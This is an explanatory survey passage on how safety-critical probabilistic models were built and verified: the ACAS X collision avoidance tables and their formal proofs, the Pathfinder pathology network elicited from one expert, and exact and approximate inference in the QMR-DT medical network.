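Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the development team to check the table against a formal proof, described in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They couldn't prove that collisions never happen, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help.

The researchers began with a second, simpler model that contains no probabilities. It assumes that the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the pilot complies within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration. Within those limits the pilot may do anything, as in the nondeterministic models of Guaranteed Safe AI. For each advisory, they derived a formula for the *safe region*, the set of situations in which following the advisory cannot lead to a near collision. They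 proved the formulas correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

A computer then compared these formulas with the table at all 648,591,384,375 of the table's grid points. With a pilot delay of three seconds, the table's advice was either safe or impossible to improve on at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the advice could lead to a near collision even though a safer advisory existed.

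In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher. It is descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the ACAS X aircraft climbs at the same rate. If both maintain these rates, they cross in altitude while still far apart horizontally and pass with about 1,000 feet of vertical separation. The table's advisory was "do not climb". If the pilot follows it and levels off, the aircraft are 67 feet apart vertically 22 seconds later. The designers traced the error largely to how horizontal timing was estimated in the table, and began correcting it.

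Most of the 15 billion points are probably less serious. The proof requires an advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, whereas ACAS X re-evaluates its advisory every second and would often correct a bad one in time. The comparison could also have missed problems, because it ignored the costs that the system adds during the lookup and checked only the grid points, while in flight the system interpolates between them. The work didn't prove that ACAS X as flown is safe. It was valuable mainly because the second model made different simplifications, so comparing the two could reveal mistakes in the first.

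Later proofs relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for follow-up advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer) treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder aircraft also makes choices, because earlier analyses had severely restricted how the intruder could fly.

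### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, also advises turns. Its horizontal table had seven variables and took up more than 2 GB, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each had 300 neurons across six hidden layers, and together they needed less than 3 MB.

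The networks were harder to check than the table. An engineer can look up any entry in a table, but a network might give a bad answer between tested inputs. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that either proves that a network's outputs always satisfy a given property or finds an input that violates it. One property was that the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

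The program's developers checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on dozens. Seven held wherever the program finished, although one took about four and a half days of computing and still ran out of time on four networks. Two failed, and the check of the tenth never finished. One of the two failures was acceptable behaviour, so the property itself was wrong. The program used rounded arithmetic, which its developers acknowledge leaves a small gap in the guarantee.

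Each of these properties concerns a single decision, but a collision results from a series of decisions. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) lists the cumulative effect of these decisions among the main difficulties of verification. Researchers who analyzed complete encounters later found starting positions from which these early networks led to collisions, even with perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advisories and an intruder that flew straight.

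The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark, and the method has spread to other kinds of network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which process images. Storing the original table more compactly also saves memory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) uses graphs of yes-or-no tests, which can reproduce a table exactly, so there is no neural network to verify.

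### Certification and the Washington collision

RTCA, the American body that sets avionics standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the FAA's standard for equipment makers took effect in February 2020. Adoption was slow. Maggard (2023) reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems* that no manufacturer had yet applied for approval under the new standard, although the FAA had stopped accepting applications for new TCAS equipment in March 2022. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe approved ACAS Xa in March 2025 and that the system is now in service, replacing TCAS as airlines renew their avionics. The system therefore has a short record in everyday use, and the evidence that it is safer than TCAS still comes mainly from simulation.

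In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. The jet carried the collision avoidance system TCAS, which warned the crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision but did not tell them to climb or descend. It was working as designed, because TCAS does not issue those instructions to aircraft descending below 900 feet, to limit needless alerts near airports.

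Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) simulated the same flight with ACAS Xa. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the traffic warning came eight seconds earlier, but that ACAS Xa still would not have advised the pilots to climb or descend, because it used the same 900-foot limit. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The fault lay in the limit, which people had set years earlier for a different system, and a better model couldn't help while that limit overrode it. The NTSB has asked the FAA to study lower limits and to require ACAS X on new and existing airliners.

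### What made the method possible

Engineers could solve the model exactly because it had so few variables. Each additional variable with ten possible values makes the table ten times larger, so six more would increase it from 300 MB to 300 TB. An AI agent that runs a business or answers strangers' questions faces far more than eleven relevant variables, and nobody could list them all in advance.

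The physics was also known. An airliner can change its vertical speed only so fast, no matter what the pilot does, which limits what the model has to cover. There are no comparable equations for how a customer will react to an email. An encounter is also over within about a minute, so errors have little time to build up, while an agent's project may last for weeks.

Software agents leave detailed records of what they do, but these are harder to reuse for testing than radar recordings. Engineers could replay a radar recording with a new table because the intruder would mostly have flown the same path whichever system the other aircraft carried. They can't do this with a recorded negotiation, because the other side would have answered differently if the agent had said something different.

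The specification was also narrow. Radar can measure whether two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, and almost everyone agrees that they shouldn't. There is no similar way to measure whether an agent's advice harmed someone, and people often disagree about what counts as harm. Even for aircraft, committees took years to settle how many needless alerts to accept for each avoided collision.

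Some AI systems meet most of these conditions, such as one that steers a drone or controls the pressure in a tank. Engineers could probably apply the ACAS X method to these systems almost unchanged. An open-ended agent might use the method for individual physical tasks, but people would need another way to judge everything else the agent does.

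## Pathfinder: eliciting a diagnostic network from one expert

The engineers behind ACAS X could learn how aircraft behave from hundreds of thousands of radar recordings. In many fields nobody has kept such records, so the numbers in a model have to come from people. Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, is an unusually well-documented example. David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Larry Fagan of Stanford University started the project in 1983 with Bharat Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California. Nathwani supplied the network's probabilities from his own judgement.

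A pathologist examines a slice of tissue under a microscope and tells the patient's doctor which disease it shows. Lymph nodes are among the hardest tissues to diagnose. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a review of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which specialists changed up to 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases. If a pathologist mistakes Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for mononucleosis, a benign infection that can resemble it, the patient can die from the delay in treatment.

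Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases and over 100 features that a pathologist can see in the tissue. The user reports a few features, and the program applies Bayes' rule to give each disease a probability. It then suggests what to look at next, weighing how much each observation could improve the diagnosis against its cost. In one demonstration, four observations left a single possibility, the early phase of AIDS. The program assumes that the patient has exactly one of its diseases, which is reasonable because two diseases rarely appear in the same part of the same lymph node.

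### Early versions

The first Pathfinder used if-then rules without probabilities, and it frustrated Nathwani with questions irrelevant to the diseases still under consideration. The team then tried a method inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability for combining evidence. Later, they switched the program to Bayes' rule without telling Nathwani. Heckerman recalls in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013, first presented in 1988) that after several cases Nathwani exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

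Nathwani's probabilities were a bigger problem than the method. He had given a probability of zero to many features that he thought he would never see in a particular disease. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so one such feature rules the disease out, however strongly the other evidence supports it. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) reports that the program got more than 10% of early test cases wrong because an unlikely but possible feature had ruled out the correct disease.

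The order of the questions also mattered. Nathwani had worked through all the features of one disease before moving on to the next. He found that he much preferred comparing one feature across diseases, so he supplied all the numbers again in that order.

Specialists used the same terms differently, so the terms needed definitions. When they called a type of cell "rare", one meant one to five cells in a four-square-centimetre section and another meant one to ten. Four of them agreed on definitions for most features, and Nathwani settled the rest.

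This work led to a simple version of Pathfinder, which wrongly assumed that features are independent of one another once the disease is known. In certain diseases, for example, abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) make it much more likely that the channels between them are damaged. A program that treats these two signs as independent gives them too much weight when they occur together.

### Drawing the graph two diseases at a time

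Heckerman and Nathwani tried to represent such links by drawing a full Bayesian network, but failed because the field was so broad that they weren't comfortable judging which features were independent. Heckerman then invented the *similarity network*, which lets an expert build a large graph from many small ones.

Heckerman explains the method with five causes of a sore throat. The expert first draws lines between diseases that are easy to confuse, until the lines connect all five. For each line, the expert imagines that the patient has one of the two diseases and draws a small Bayesian network with only the features that help to tell them apart. For example, pus on the tonsils helps to distinguish strep throat from a viral infection. The presence of pus also depends on how many tonsils are affected, so an arrow joins these two features. A program then merges the small networks, keeping every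 variable and arrow that appears in any of them.

The expert never has to compare diseases that look nothing alike. If a feature is equally likely in both diseases of every neighbouring pair along a chain, it must be equally likely in all the diseases on that chain. This is why the lines have to connect every disease.

Nathwani took about three hours to draw the lines connecting the lymph-node diseases and another 32 hours to build the small networks. About the first third of these networks supplied most of the arrows in the final graph.

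Heckerman proved that merging the small networks in this way adds no claim of independence that the expert wouldn't accept. The proof assumes that no probability in the model is zero, but Pathfinder has many zeros. Nathwani therefore spent over eight hours checking whether he believed what the merged graph implied, which he called "quite painful". Heckerman concedes that someone who finds it hard to draw a graph shouldn't be expected to validate it. Level 3 of the Guaranteed Safe AI scale requires experts to audit an entire causal model. Nathwani struggled to do this for a graph of about a hundred variables that he had just helped to draw, in a field he knew better than almost anyone.

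### From 74,854 probabilities to 13,736

The extra arrows raised the number of probabilities needed from 16,620 in the simple version to 74,854 in the full one. Heckerman reduced the work with a second device, the *partition*. For each feature, the expert sorts the diseases into groups within which the feature is equally likely, and gives one set of probabilities per group. One feature needed only five groups for all 63 diseases. For necrosis, the presence of dead cells, Nathwani grouped the diseases by how aggressive they are, because aggressive diseases kill cells faster than the body can clear them away. He supplied 13,736 probabilities, and the software derived the other 61,118 from them.

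Partitions also made Nathwani's probabilities more consistent. He could rarely repeat a probability to more than one significant figure, so when he had judged each disease separately, he gave slightly different numbers to diseases he considered alike. The program treated these accidental differences as evidence.

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) reports these working times. It rounds the total for the full version up to about 85 hours.

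| Task | Simple version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Listing diseases and features | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Drawing the graph | None | 35 hours |
| Supplying probabilities | 40 hours | 39 hours |
| Total | About 48 hours | About 85 hours |

This is little time for a network of this size, but Nathwani gave each probability in about ten seconds on average. The total also leaves out testing and correction. Heckerman thanks him for four months of "painstaking work" on building and evaluating the model. When the network was running, most updates took less than a second, although those for a few features in the most tangled part of the graph took almost 20 minutes.

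### The 53-case evaluation

Heckerman and Nathwani then tested whether the full version was worth the extra effort. They took 53 cases in sequence from a library of cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A community pathologist looked at the slides and entered what she saw into both versions. Nathwani read her list of features and rated each version's probabilities from 0 to 10, without knowing which version had produced them.

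The simple version scored 7.99 on average and the full version 8.94 (p = 0.007, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about seven times in a thousand). The ratings differed by more than 1.5 points in 15 cases, and the full version scored higher in 12 of them.

Heckerman and Nathwani traced the reasons case by case, and some cases had more than one. In three of the wins, the pathologist had reported features that depend on each other, which the arrows were meant to handle. In five others, the arrows helped indirectly by splitting a hard question into easier ones. For example, Nathwani could say which type of large cell predominates in a given disease and what colour each type tends to be, instead of estimating the colour of the large cells in that disease directly. Partitions helped in four cases.

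In two more, Nathwani had learned something. He had originally said that certain clusters of cells never occur in most diseases. While testing the program, he saw a few in diseases where he had ruled them out, and after watching for them in his daily work for a year, he gave better numbers. When he disagreed with a diagnosis during testing, he could usually find and correct the responsible entry easily, but he found this mistake only because he happened to see cases that contradicted it.

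Two of the three losses came from worse probabilities that nobody could explain. The third came from an error in maintaining the model. Heckerman and Nathwani illustrate this kind of error with cat-scratch disease. Nathwani believed that some necrosis is always present in this disease, so the probability of no necrosis was zero. Another feature, the break-up of the nuclei of dying cells, depends on both the disease and the necrosis. Its probabilities for cat-scratch disease *without* necrosis didn't matter, so the software stored zeros as placeholders.

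Suppose someone learns of an exception and changes the probability of no necrosis from 0 to 0.02, but forgets to update the placeholders. When a pathologist reports no necrosis and anything about the nuclei, the program multiplies 0.02 by zero and still rules out cat-scratch disease. Heckerman and Nathwani checked for this kind of error but still made it several times in late changes to the model, and one of these errors affected a test case.

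A program could have caught this error, because the probabilities of a feature's possible values must add up to 1 and the placeholders add up to 0. Heckerman suggested having the software point out the missing numbers whenever someone changes a zero. This kind of check could not have found Nathwani's mistake about the clusters of cells, because those numbers were consistent.

### Measuring mistakes in micromorts

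Because a gain of one point on a ten-point scale doesn't show whether the extra hours were worthwhile, Heckerman and Nathwani estimated how much harm each version's mistakes would do to a patient, in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). Nathwani imagined having one disease while his doctors believed he had another, and said what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy again. Even with shortcuts, these judgments took about 60 hours, longer than supplying all the probabilities.

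Here is how the calculation works, with invented numbers. From the list of features, Nathwani puts the chance of Hodgkin's disease at 10% and of mononucleosis at 90%. Missing Hodgkin's costs 300,000 micromorts, and treating mononucleosis as Hodgkin's costs 20,000. The expected costs are

diagnosing mononucleosis: 0.1 × 300,000 = 30,000
diagnosing Hodgkin's: 0.9 × 20,000 = 18,000

so it is better to act on Hodgkin's, although it is the less likely disease. If Pathfinder puts the chance of Hodgkin's at 5%, the costs become 15,000 and 19,000, and it chooses mononucleosis. By Nathwani's probabilities, this choice is 12,000 micromorts worse than the best one. A single case like this would add 226 micromorts to the average over 53 cases.

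The actual average was 340 micromorts for the simple version and 16 for the full one. Nathwani valued his own risk of death at $20 per micromort, which makes the improvement worth about $6,000 per case. At that rate, the extra work would pay for itself after three cases. The evidence for the improvement is fairly weak (p = 0.08). The simple version's best diagnosis matched Nathwani's in 47 cases and the full version's in 50, so the whole difference depends on a few patients. The calculation also assumes that a pathologist would never overrule the program.

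A patient who dreads chemotherapy might weigh these outcomes very differently. Heckerman and colleagues found that the program's choice of diagnosis could change significantly with the patient's values, so they didn't let Pathfinder recommend a diagnosis. It shows the probabilities and suggests what to examine next, and those suggestions hardly depended on the values. A guardrail can't avoid the problem this way, because it has to decide whether to block an action.

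### The expert as judge

Nathwani supplied the model's probabilities and judged how bad each mistake would be. He also rated the results, and his opinion of each case served as the correct answer. He did not know which version he was rating, so he could not favour one on purpose. But a network built from his opinions ought to agree with them, and if he was wrong about a disease, the network would be wrong in the same way and still score well. The test therefore shows only that the full version largely agreed with him, although Heckerman and Nathwani conclude that it was at least as accurate as the expert.

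They didn't use the patients' true diagnoses because the community pathologist sometimes missed or misread features, and they didn't want to blame the network for her mistakes. In a separate study that did use the true diagnoses, mistakes of this kind completely hid the difference between the two versions, so the improvement from the 37 extra hours couldn't be seen. Leaving out the pathologist's mistakes is a fair way to compare two models, but a patient is affected by both her errors and the model's.

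### How precise the numbers must be

Because Nathwani gave his probabilities so quickly, it matters how much imprecise ones could reduce the program's accuracy. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013, first presented in 1990), Ng and Abramson added random errors to all the conditional probabilities at once and ran the program on 60 textbook cases. The original network ranked the correct disease first in 98.3% of them. Errors with a standard deviation of only 0.005 reduced this to 90%, and errors of 0.05 reduced it to about 71%. The drop at 0.005 was alarming because no expert can distinguish a probability of 0.30 from one of 0.305.

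A year later Ng and Abramson published a follow-up that corrected their result. In the first test they had also changed probabilities of 0 and 1, which made impossible events possible. They had added errors of the same size to large and small probabilities, though an error of 0.005 would make a feature that occurs in one patient in 10,000 about fifty times as likely. In the follow-up they left the zeros and ones alone and added the errors to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that probabilities near 0 or 1 moved much less. Accuracy then stayed at about 96% for errors of up to 0.1 and fell to 90.3% at 0.25.

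Part of this improvement comes from the change of scale, since an error of 0.1 in log-odds moves a probability by at most about 0.025. But errors of 0.025 cut accuracy to 78% in the first test. Most of the remaining gap must come from probabilities at or near 0 and 1, so an expert should assess these most carefully.

The follow-up is less reassuring than it looks, though, because Nathwani could rarely repeat a number to more than one significant figure. Anything from 0.25 to 0.35 rounds to 0.3, which in log-odds is an error of about 0.25 in either direction, the same level at which accuracy fell to 90.3%. Partitions probably helped, because they prevent similar diseases from getting different errors.

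Most experts are also less comfortable with probabilities than Nathwani was. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, write that experts are often reluctant to give all the numbers a network needs, because they feel they have to be exact and know they can't be. One technique is to ask the expert to imagine 100 patients with a disease and mark on a scale how many would show a symptom. This is quick but can be very inaccurate. More careful techniques ask the expert to choose between a bet that wins a prize if the symptom appears and a bet that wins the same prize with a known probability. The interviewer adjusts that probability until the expert has no preference. Asking for thousands of numbers this way would take far too long.

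Coupé and colleagues therefore propose starting with rough estimates, each with a plausible range, and spending the expert's time only on those that matter. Their fictitious example concerns a cancer that may spread. It spreads in 20% of patients, and 20% of these get a brain tumour, as do 5% of the others. The overall chance of a brain tumour is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08

or 8%. The 20% figure for patients whose cancer has spread could plausibly be anything from 5% to 50%, which would put the overall chance between 5% and 14%. The 5% figure for the others could be anything from 0% to 25%, which would put it between 4% and 24%. The interviewer should work on the second number first, although its range is narrower, because it applies to four patients in five. The procedure stops when the network behaves well enough, when more precision would cost more than it is worth, or when the expert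 has nothing more to offer.

The procedure can't reveal an error outside the range that the expert considered plausible.

### Intellipath in use

In 1988 the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling Intellipath, a commercial version of Pathfinder with a videodisc of sample images. By about 1992, some 200 pathologists were using it, and editions covered ten other kinds of tissue and cell sample. It is unclear how long Intellipath stayed on sale.

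In a 1995 comparison, Intellipath was much less accurate than Professor Amadeus, a rival system that matched each case against defined diagnostic patterns without using probabilities. The test involved three pathologists and 57 lymph-node biopsies. Intellipath was right in 63.2% to 71.9% of cases, depending on the pathologist's experience, and Professor Amadeus was right in 93% to 96.5%. The evaluators attributed the gap partly to Professor Amadeus having fewer errors in its knowledge base and handling user input better.

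They were not neutral either. Two of them had helped with the 53-case evaluation, one as the pathologist who entered the features. The year before the comparison, the same two had published their own lymph-node system, which was very probably Professor Amadeus. One of them, Larry Diamond, also led a 1995 critique that questioned whether systems like Pathfinder suit diagnostic pathology at all. Intellipath went on sale several years before Heckerman and colleagues added the full network to it, so the comparison may be weak evidence about the version that took 85 hours to build. Even so, a gap of more than 20 percentage points is hard to explain by bias alone, and it shows that a program without probabilities could do very well in this field.

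Nathwani and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology*, tested whether Pathfinder helps the people who use it. Nineteen pathologists diagnosed 30 slides on which two experts had agreed. Ten of them used the program for the first 15 slides while nine worked without it, and then the groups swapped. These are the shares of correct diagnoses:

| | With Pathfinder | Without |
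|---|---|---|
| First 15 slides | 35% | 27% |
| Other 15 slides | 44% | 37% |

Overall, accuracy rose from 32% to 40% (p = 0.02). The gain was similar in both rounds, so the order of the slides probably doesn't explain it. The expert who had supplied the model again led the team, but this time he couldn't decide alone which diagnoses counted as correct, and the users were other people.

Even with Pathfinder, pathologists were wrong about six slides in ten. Pathfinder drew significantly better conclusions than they did from a given list of features, so much of the remaining error probably came from features they misread or missed under the microscope.

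## QMR-DT: the cost of inference in a network for general medicine

Pathfinder's designers could assume that a patient had exactly one of its diseases, so the program had to compare only about 60 possibilities. Doctors in general medicine can't assume this, because their patients often have several diseases at once. Around 1990, researchers at Stanford and the University of Pittsburgh, again including Heckerman and Horvitz, built a Bayesian network for general medicine called QMR-DT (Quick Medical Reference, Decision Theoretic), but computing answers from it proved harder than building it. The network covered 534 diseases, each present or absent, which gives 2⁵³⁴ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

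### Reusing Internist-1

The researchers started from Internist-1, a Pittsburgh program that diagnosed patients with scores instead of probabilities. Its developers had listed the findings (symptoms, test results and items of medical history) that go with each disease and rated from 1 to 5 how often patients with the disease have each finding. The lists in Internist-1 and its successor QMR took more than 20 person-years of work.

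In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) describe turning the lists into a two-layer network, with 40,740 arrows running from 534 diseases in the upper layer to 4,040 findings in the lower. To get probabilities, they asked one of Internist-1's main developers what the ratings meant. A rating of 1 became 2.5% and a rating of 5 became 98.5%, so every arrow has one of five values. The priors came from records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984, though only about 60% of the disease names closely matched the hospitals' codes. This took much less of the experts' time than assessing each number separately, as Nathwani had done for Pathfinder.

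### The noisy-OR

An average finding in QMR-DT has ten parents, so its full table would need 1,024 rows. Shwe and colleagues used a formula called the noisy-OR instead. It treats each disease as a separate chance to produce the finding, which is absent only if every chance fails:

P(finding | diseases) = 1 − (1 − leak) × ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The product runs over the diseases that are present, and pᵢ is the probability that disease i would produce the finding by itself. The leak is the probability that the finding appears when none of the listed diseases is present, perhaps because of a false test result or a disease that the model omits.

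Suppose diseases A, B and C cause fever with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the leak is 0.01 (the numbers are invented). These four numbers produce the whole table:

| Diseases present | Probability of fever |
|---|---|
| None | 0.010 |
| A | 0.802 |
| B | 0.505 |
| C | 0.208 |
| A and B | 0.901 |
| A and C | 0.842 |
| B and C | 0.604 |
| A, B and C | 0.921 |

In general, n numbers and a leak replace 2ⁿ rows. QMR-DT needs about 45,000 numbers, where full tables would need at least four million.

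The saving depends on the assumption that diseases act independently on a finding. This is wrong for a bone-marrow cancer and an overactive parathyroid gland, which both weaken the muscles by raising calcium in the blood. It would also be wrong for the hospital's two drugs. If each drug alone harmed one patient in a thousand, a noisy-OR would put the risk of taking both at 0.2%, although the true risk is 10%. The model would include both drugs this time, but the formula can't express an interaction between them.

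Shwe and colleagues made other simplifications and gave medical counterexamples to them. The model treats diseases as independent of one another, although a narrowed heart valve makes heart failure much more likely. It does not represent how severe a disease is. It also treats every finding as an effect of disease, so the network represents a history of smoking as an effect of a heart attack. They planned to correct whichever simplifications harmed the model's diagnoses most.

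### Why exact inference is hard

Shwe and colleagues calculated that a machine doing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to go through every combination of diseases. Heckerman's *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (2013, first presented in 1989) presents a much faster exact method, called Quickscore.

Imagine that only two diseases exist. A has a prior of 0.1 and causes fever with probability 0.8 and a rash with probability 0.5. B has a prior of 0.05 and causes fever with probability 0.5 and a rash with probability 0.8. There are no leaks. Absent findings are easy to handle, because each disease contributes one factor to a product:

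P(no fever) = (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) = 0.897

With 534 diseases, this takes 534 factors instead of a sum over 2⁵³⁴ combinations. In the same way, the probability of no rash is 0.912 and the probability of neither finding is 0.869. Findings that are present don't give such a product, so Quickscore works out their probability by subtraction:

P(fever and rash) = 1 − 0.897 − 0.912 + 0.869 = 0.060

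The two findings required four terms, and each additional finding that is present doubles that number. Twenty such findings require about a million terms, and 36 require about 69 billion.

On a Macintosh of the late 1980s, Quickscore could usually handle nine present findings in under a minute. Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011, first published in 1999), put the practical limit for exact methods at about 20 present findings. Their 48 difficult cases from hospital conferences had a median of 36 and a maximum of 61. Only four cases were within the limit, and Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that Quickscore would need an average of 50 years for cases of this kind. Quickscore also accumulates rounding errors because it adds and subtracts so many terms, and in their program these errors became a problem at around 16 findings.

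Other networks can have the same difficulty. In 1990 Gregory Cooper, a member of the QMR-DT team, proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so almost certainly no method is fast for every network. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference is also NP-hard if the answer has to be within a guaranteed distance of the right one.

Both results are about the worst case, and inference in many networks is much easier. Shwe and colleagues mention MUNIN, a network for nerve disorders with over 1,000 variables but only about 2,500 links, on which exact methods work. Inference in QMR-DT is hard because its diseases share so many findings. Jaakkola and Jordan add that the two theorems don't imply that approximation is as hard as exact inference in practice. Engineers, for example, get good approximate answers to problems in fluid mechanics that nobody can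 solve exactly.

### Approximations and their guarantees

Shwe and colleagues used a sampling program that repeatedly draws a random set of diseases and weights it by the probability of the patient's findings given those diseases. After many draws, the fraction of the total weight on sets that include a disease approximates that disease's posterior probability. These estimates reach only Level 6 on the verifier scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, because nobody knows how large the error is when the program stops.

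Rare diseases make sampling especially difficult. The rarest disease in QMR-DT has a prior of two in 100,000, so 40,000 simple draws would include it less than once on average. As in the ACAS X simulations, the program therefore draws rare and suspicious cases more often and adjusts their weights to compensate.

In the second part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues had no exact answers to check the sampler against, so they ran it twice and compared the results. The two runs agreed on simple cases but often disagreed on the difficult conference cases. Jaakkola and Jordan later ran an improved sampler twice on all 48 conference cases, with 400,000 draws each time, and still found many large disagreements.

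*Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 2013, first presented in 1999) tested a method in which neighbouring variables repeatedly update one another's probabilities. The method gives exact answers when no two variables are connected by more than one path, but in QMR-DT two diseases are often connected through several shared findings. It worked well on a network for monitoring intensive-care patients. On QMR-DT, the probabilities of nearly all diseases swung back and forth between two values in all four cases that the researchers could check. When they adjusted the method to damp the swings, the probabilities settled in most cases, but some were badly wrong. Unlike the swings, these errors would have been undetectable to a user.

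Jaakkola and Jordan's own method is *variational*, meaning that it replaces a difficult formula with a simpler one, adjusted to fit as closely as possible. They calculated up to 12 or 16 of a patient's present findings exactly. For each of the others, they used a formula whose value is never too low and which has the same convenient product form as the formula for an absent finding. This took 0.29 seconds per difficult case. To see the 20 most probable diseases, a doctor would have had to read the top 30 on the method's list, compared with the top 70 on the list from a sampler that ran for almost nine seconds. The comparison covers only the 24 cases in which long sampling runs gave a believable reference answer.

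These quick estimates can be too high or too low. Jaakkola and Jordan added a second formula, whose result is never too high, so that they could also calculate an interval certain to contain each disease's exact posterior. About a third of the intervals were narrow, but nearly half were too wide to be useful, partly because of rounding errors in Quickscore, which did the exact part of the calculation.

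Morris, in *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN2O Networks* (2013, first presented in 2001), trained a neural network to do the inference. QMR-DT wasn't publicly available, so Morris built a similar model, generated millions of imaginary patients from it, and trained the network to predict their diseases from their findings. The trained network could diagnose a new patient in a single pass. It ranked diagnoses better than the sampling and variational methods when the patients resembled its training data, and did well in most other tests. But a trained network provides no limit on its error for any particular patient.

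Morris also noticed a problem with the exact answers that researchers had used as their standard. Doctors are much more likely to record an abnormal finding than a normal one, so an unmentioned finding is probably absent. Quickscore computes exact answers for a model that leaves out how doctors choose what to report. It therefore ignores unmentioned findings, which can noticeably change the posterior.

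### Accuracy on test cases

Middleton and colleagues began with 62 cases written to teach doctors. They excluded 21 because the patient's disease was missing from QMR or Internist-1, so no method of inference could have found the right diagnosis in about a third of the cases. They used others for development and tested the programs on 23 new cases, each with a single disease.

| | QMR's original scores | QMR-DT with sampling | Bayes' rule, one disease only |
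|---|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 48% | 52% | 57% |
| Correct disease in the top five | 91% | 78% | 87% |
| Time per case | 5 to 20 seconds | 94 minutes on average | 3 seconds on average |

The difference in accuracy between QMR and QMR-DT was not statistically significant. The version that assumes each patient has one disease had an advantage, because that was true of every patient in the test. Still, the 94 minutes of sampling brought no visible benefit on these cases, and Middleton and colleagues hadn't yet tested patients with several diseases.

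Giving every disease the same prior made little difference to the rankings, but they became significantly worse when every finding had the same tiny leak probability, which is the chance that something outside the model causes the finding. The number of cases in which the correct disease fell outside the top 20 rose from three to seven. The rankings were therefore sensitive to one of the roughest parts of the model, since the original leak probabilities were based on one doctor's judgements about 44 findings.

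In another case, QMR-DT at first gave the correct diagnosis, a hormonal disorder, a probability of zero. All 3,000 patients with the disorder in the hospital statistics were women, so the program had ruled it out for men. Nathwani's zeros had caused the same kind of error in Pathfinder. The researchers spotted the error in QMR-DT because they knew the correct diagnosis, and a better inference algorithm would have produced the same error.

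Berner and colleagues ran a larger test of four commercial programs, QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel, in *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994). Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult real cases. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, and none was best on every measure. They also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had missed but considered relevant. The test used QMR's original scores, so it provides no evidence about the Bayesian network. QMR-DT became known mainly as a benchmark for inference algorithms.

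### What computers can do in 2026

Faster computers have raised the limit. By rough arithmetic, a modern graphics chip that does 10 trillion multiplications a second could compute Quickscore's 69 billion terms for the median conference case in about four seconds, if rounding errors didn't spoil the result. The case with 61 findings would still take about four years.

Current exact methods often turn a network into a logical formula and add up the weights of its solutions, a task called weighted model counting. Programs first compile the formula into a form that makes the addition quick. *Exploiting Evidence in Probabilistic Inference* (2012, first presented in 2005) applied compilation to random networks with 600 diseases and 4,100 findings. This method did at least as well as Quickscore and gave the probabilities of all 600 diseases at once. *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*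 (2025) reports that such programs work well in practice, although the general problem remains intractable, and shows how exact fractions can remove rounding errors.

We can also use compiled networks to calculate how much uncertainty about the model's own probabilities affects the answer, which would be useful when a decision is close to a threshold. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) proves that this calculation is easy for one family of compiled forms but intractable for three others.

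Much of the recent work on approximation follows Morris's idea under the name *amortized inference*, in which a long training run makes many later answers quick. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026) describes networks that produce an answer in about four seconds, where Stan, a standard sampling program, needs 35 minutes. Training takes 12 hours, so the networks save time overall after about 21 answers. Their results closely matched Stan's on models with more than 6,500 unknown quantities. However, these were statistical models of grouped data, with a very different structure from QMR-DT, and the method is typically reliable only when the number of groups is within the range used in training.

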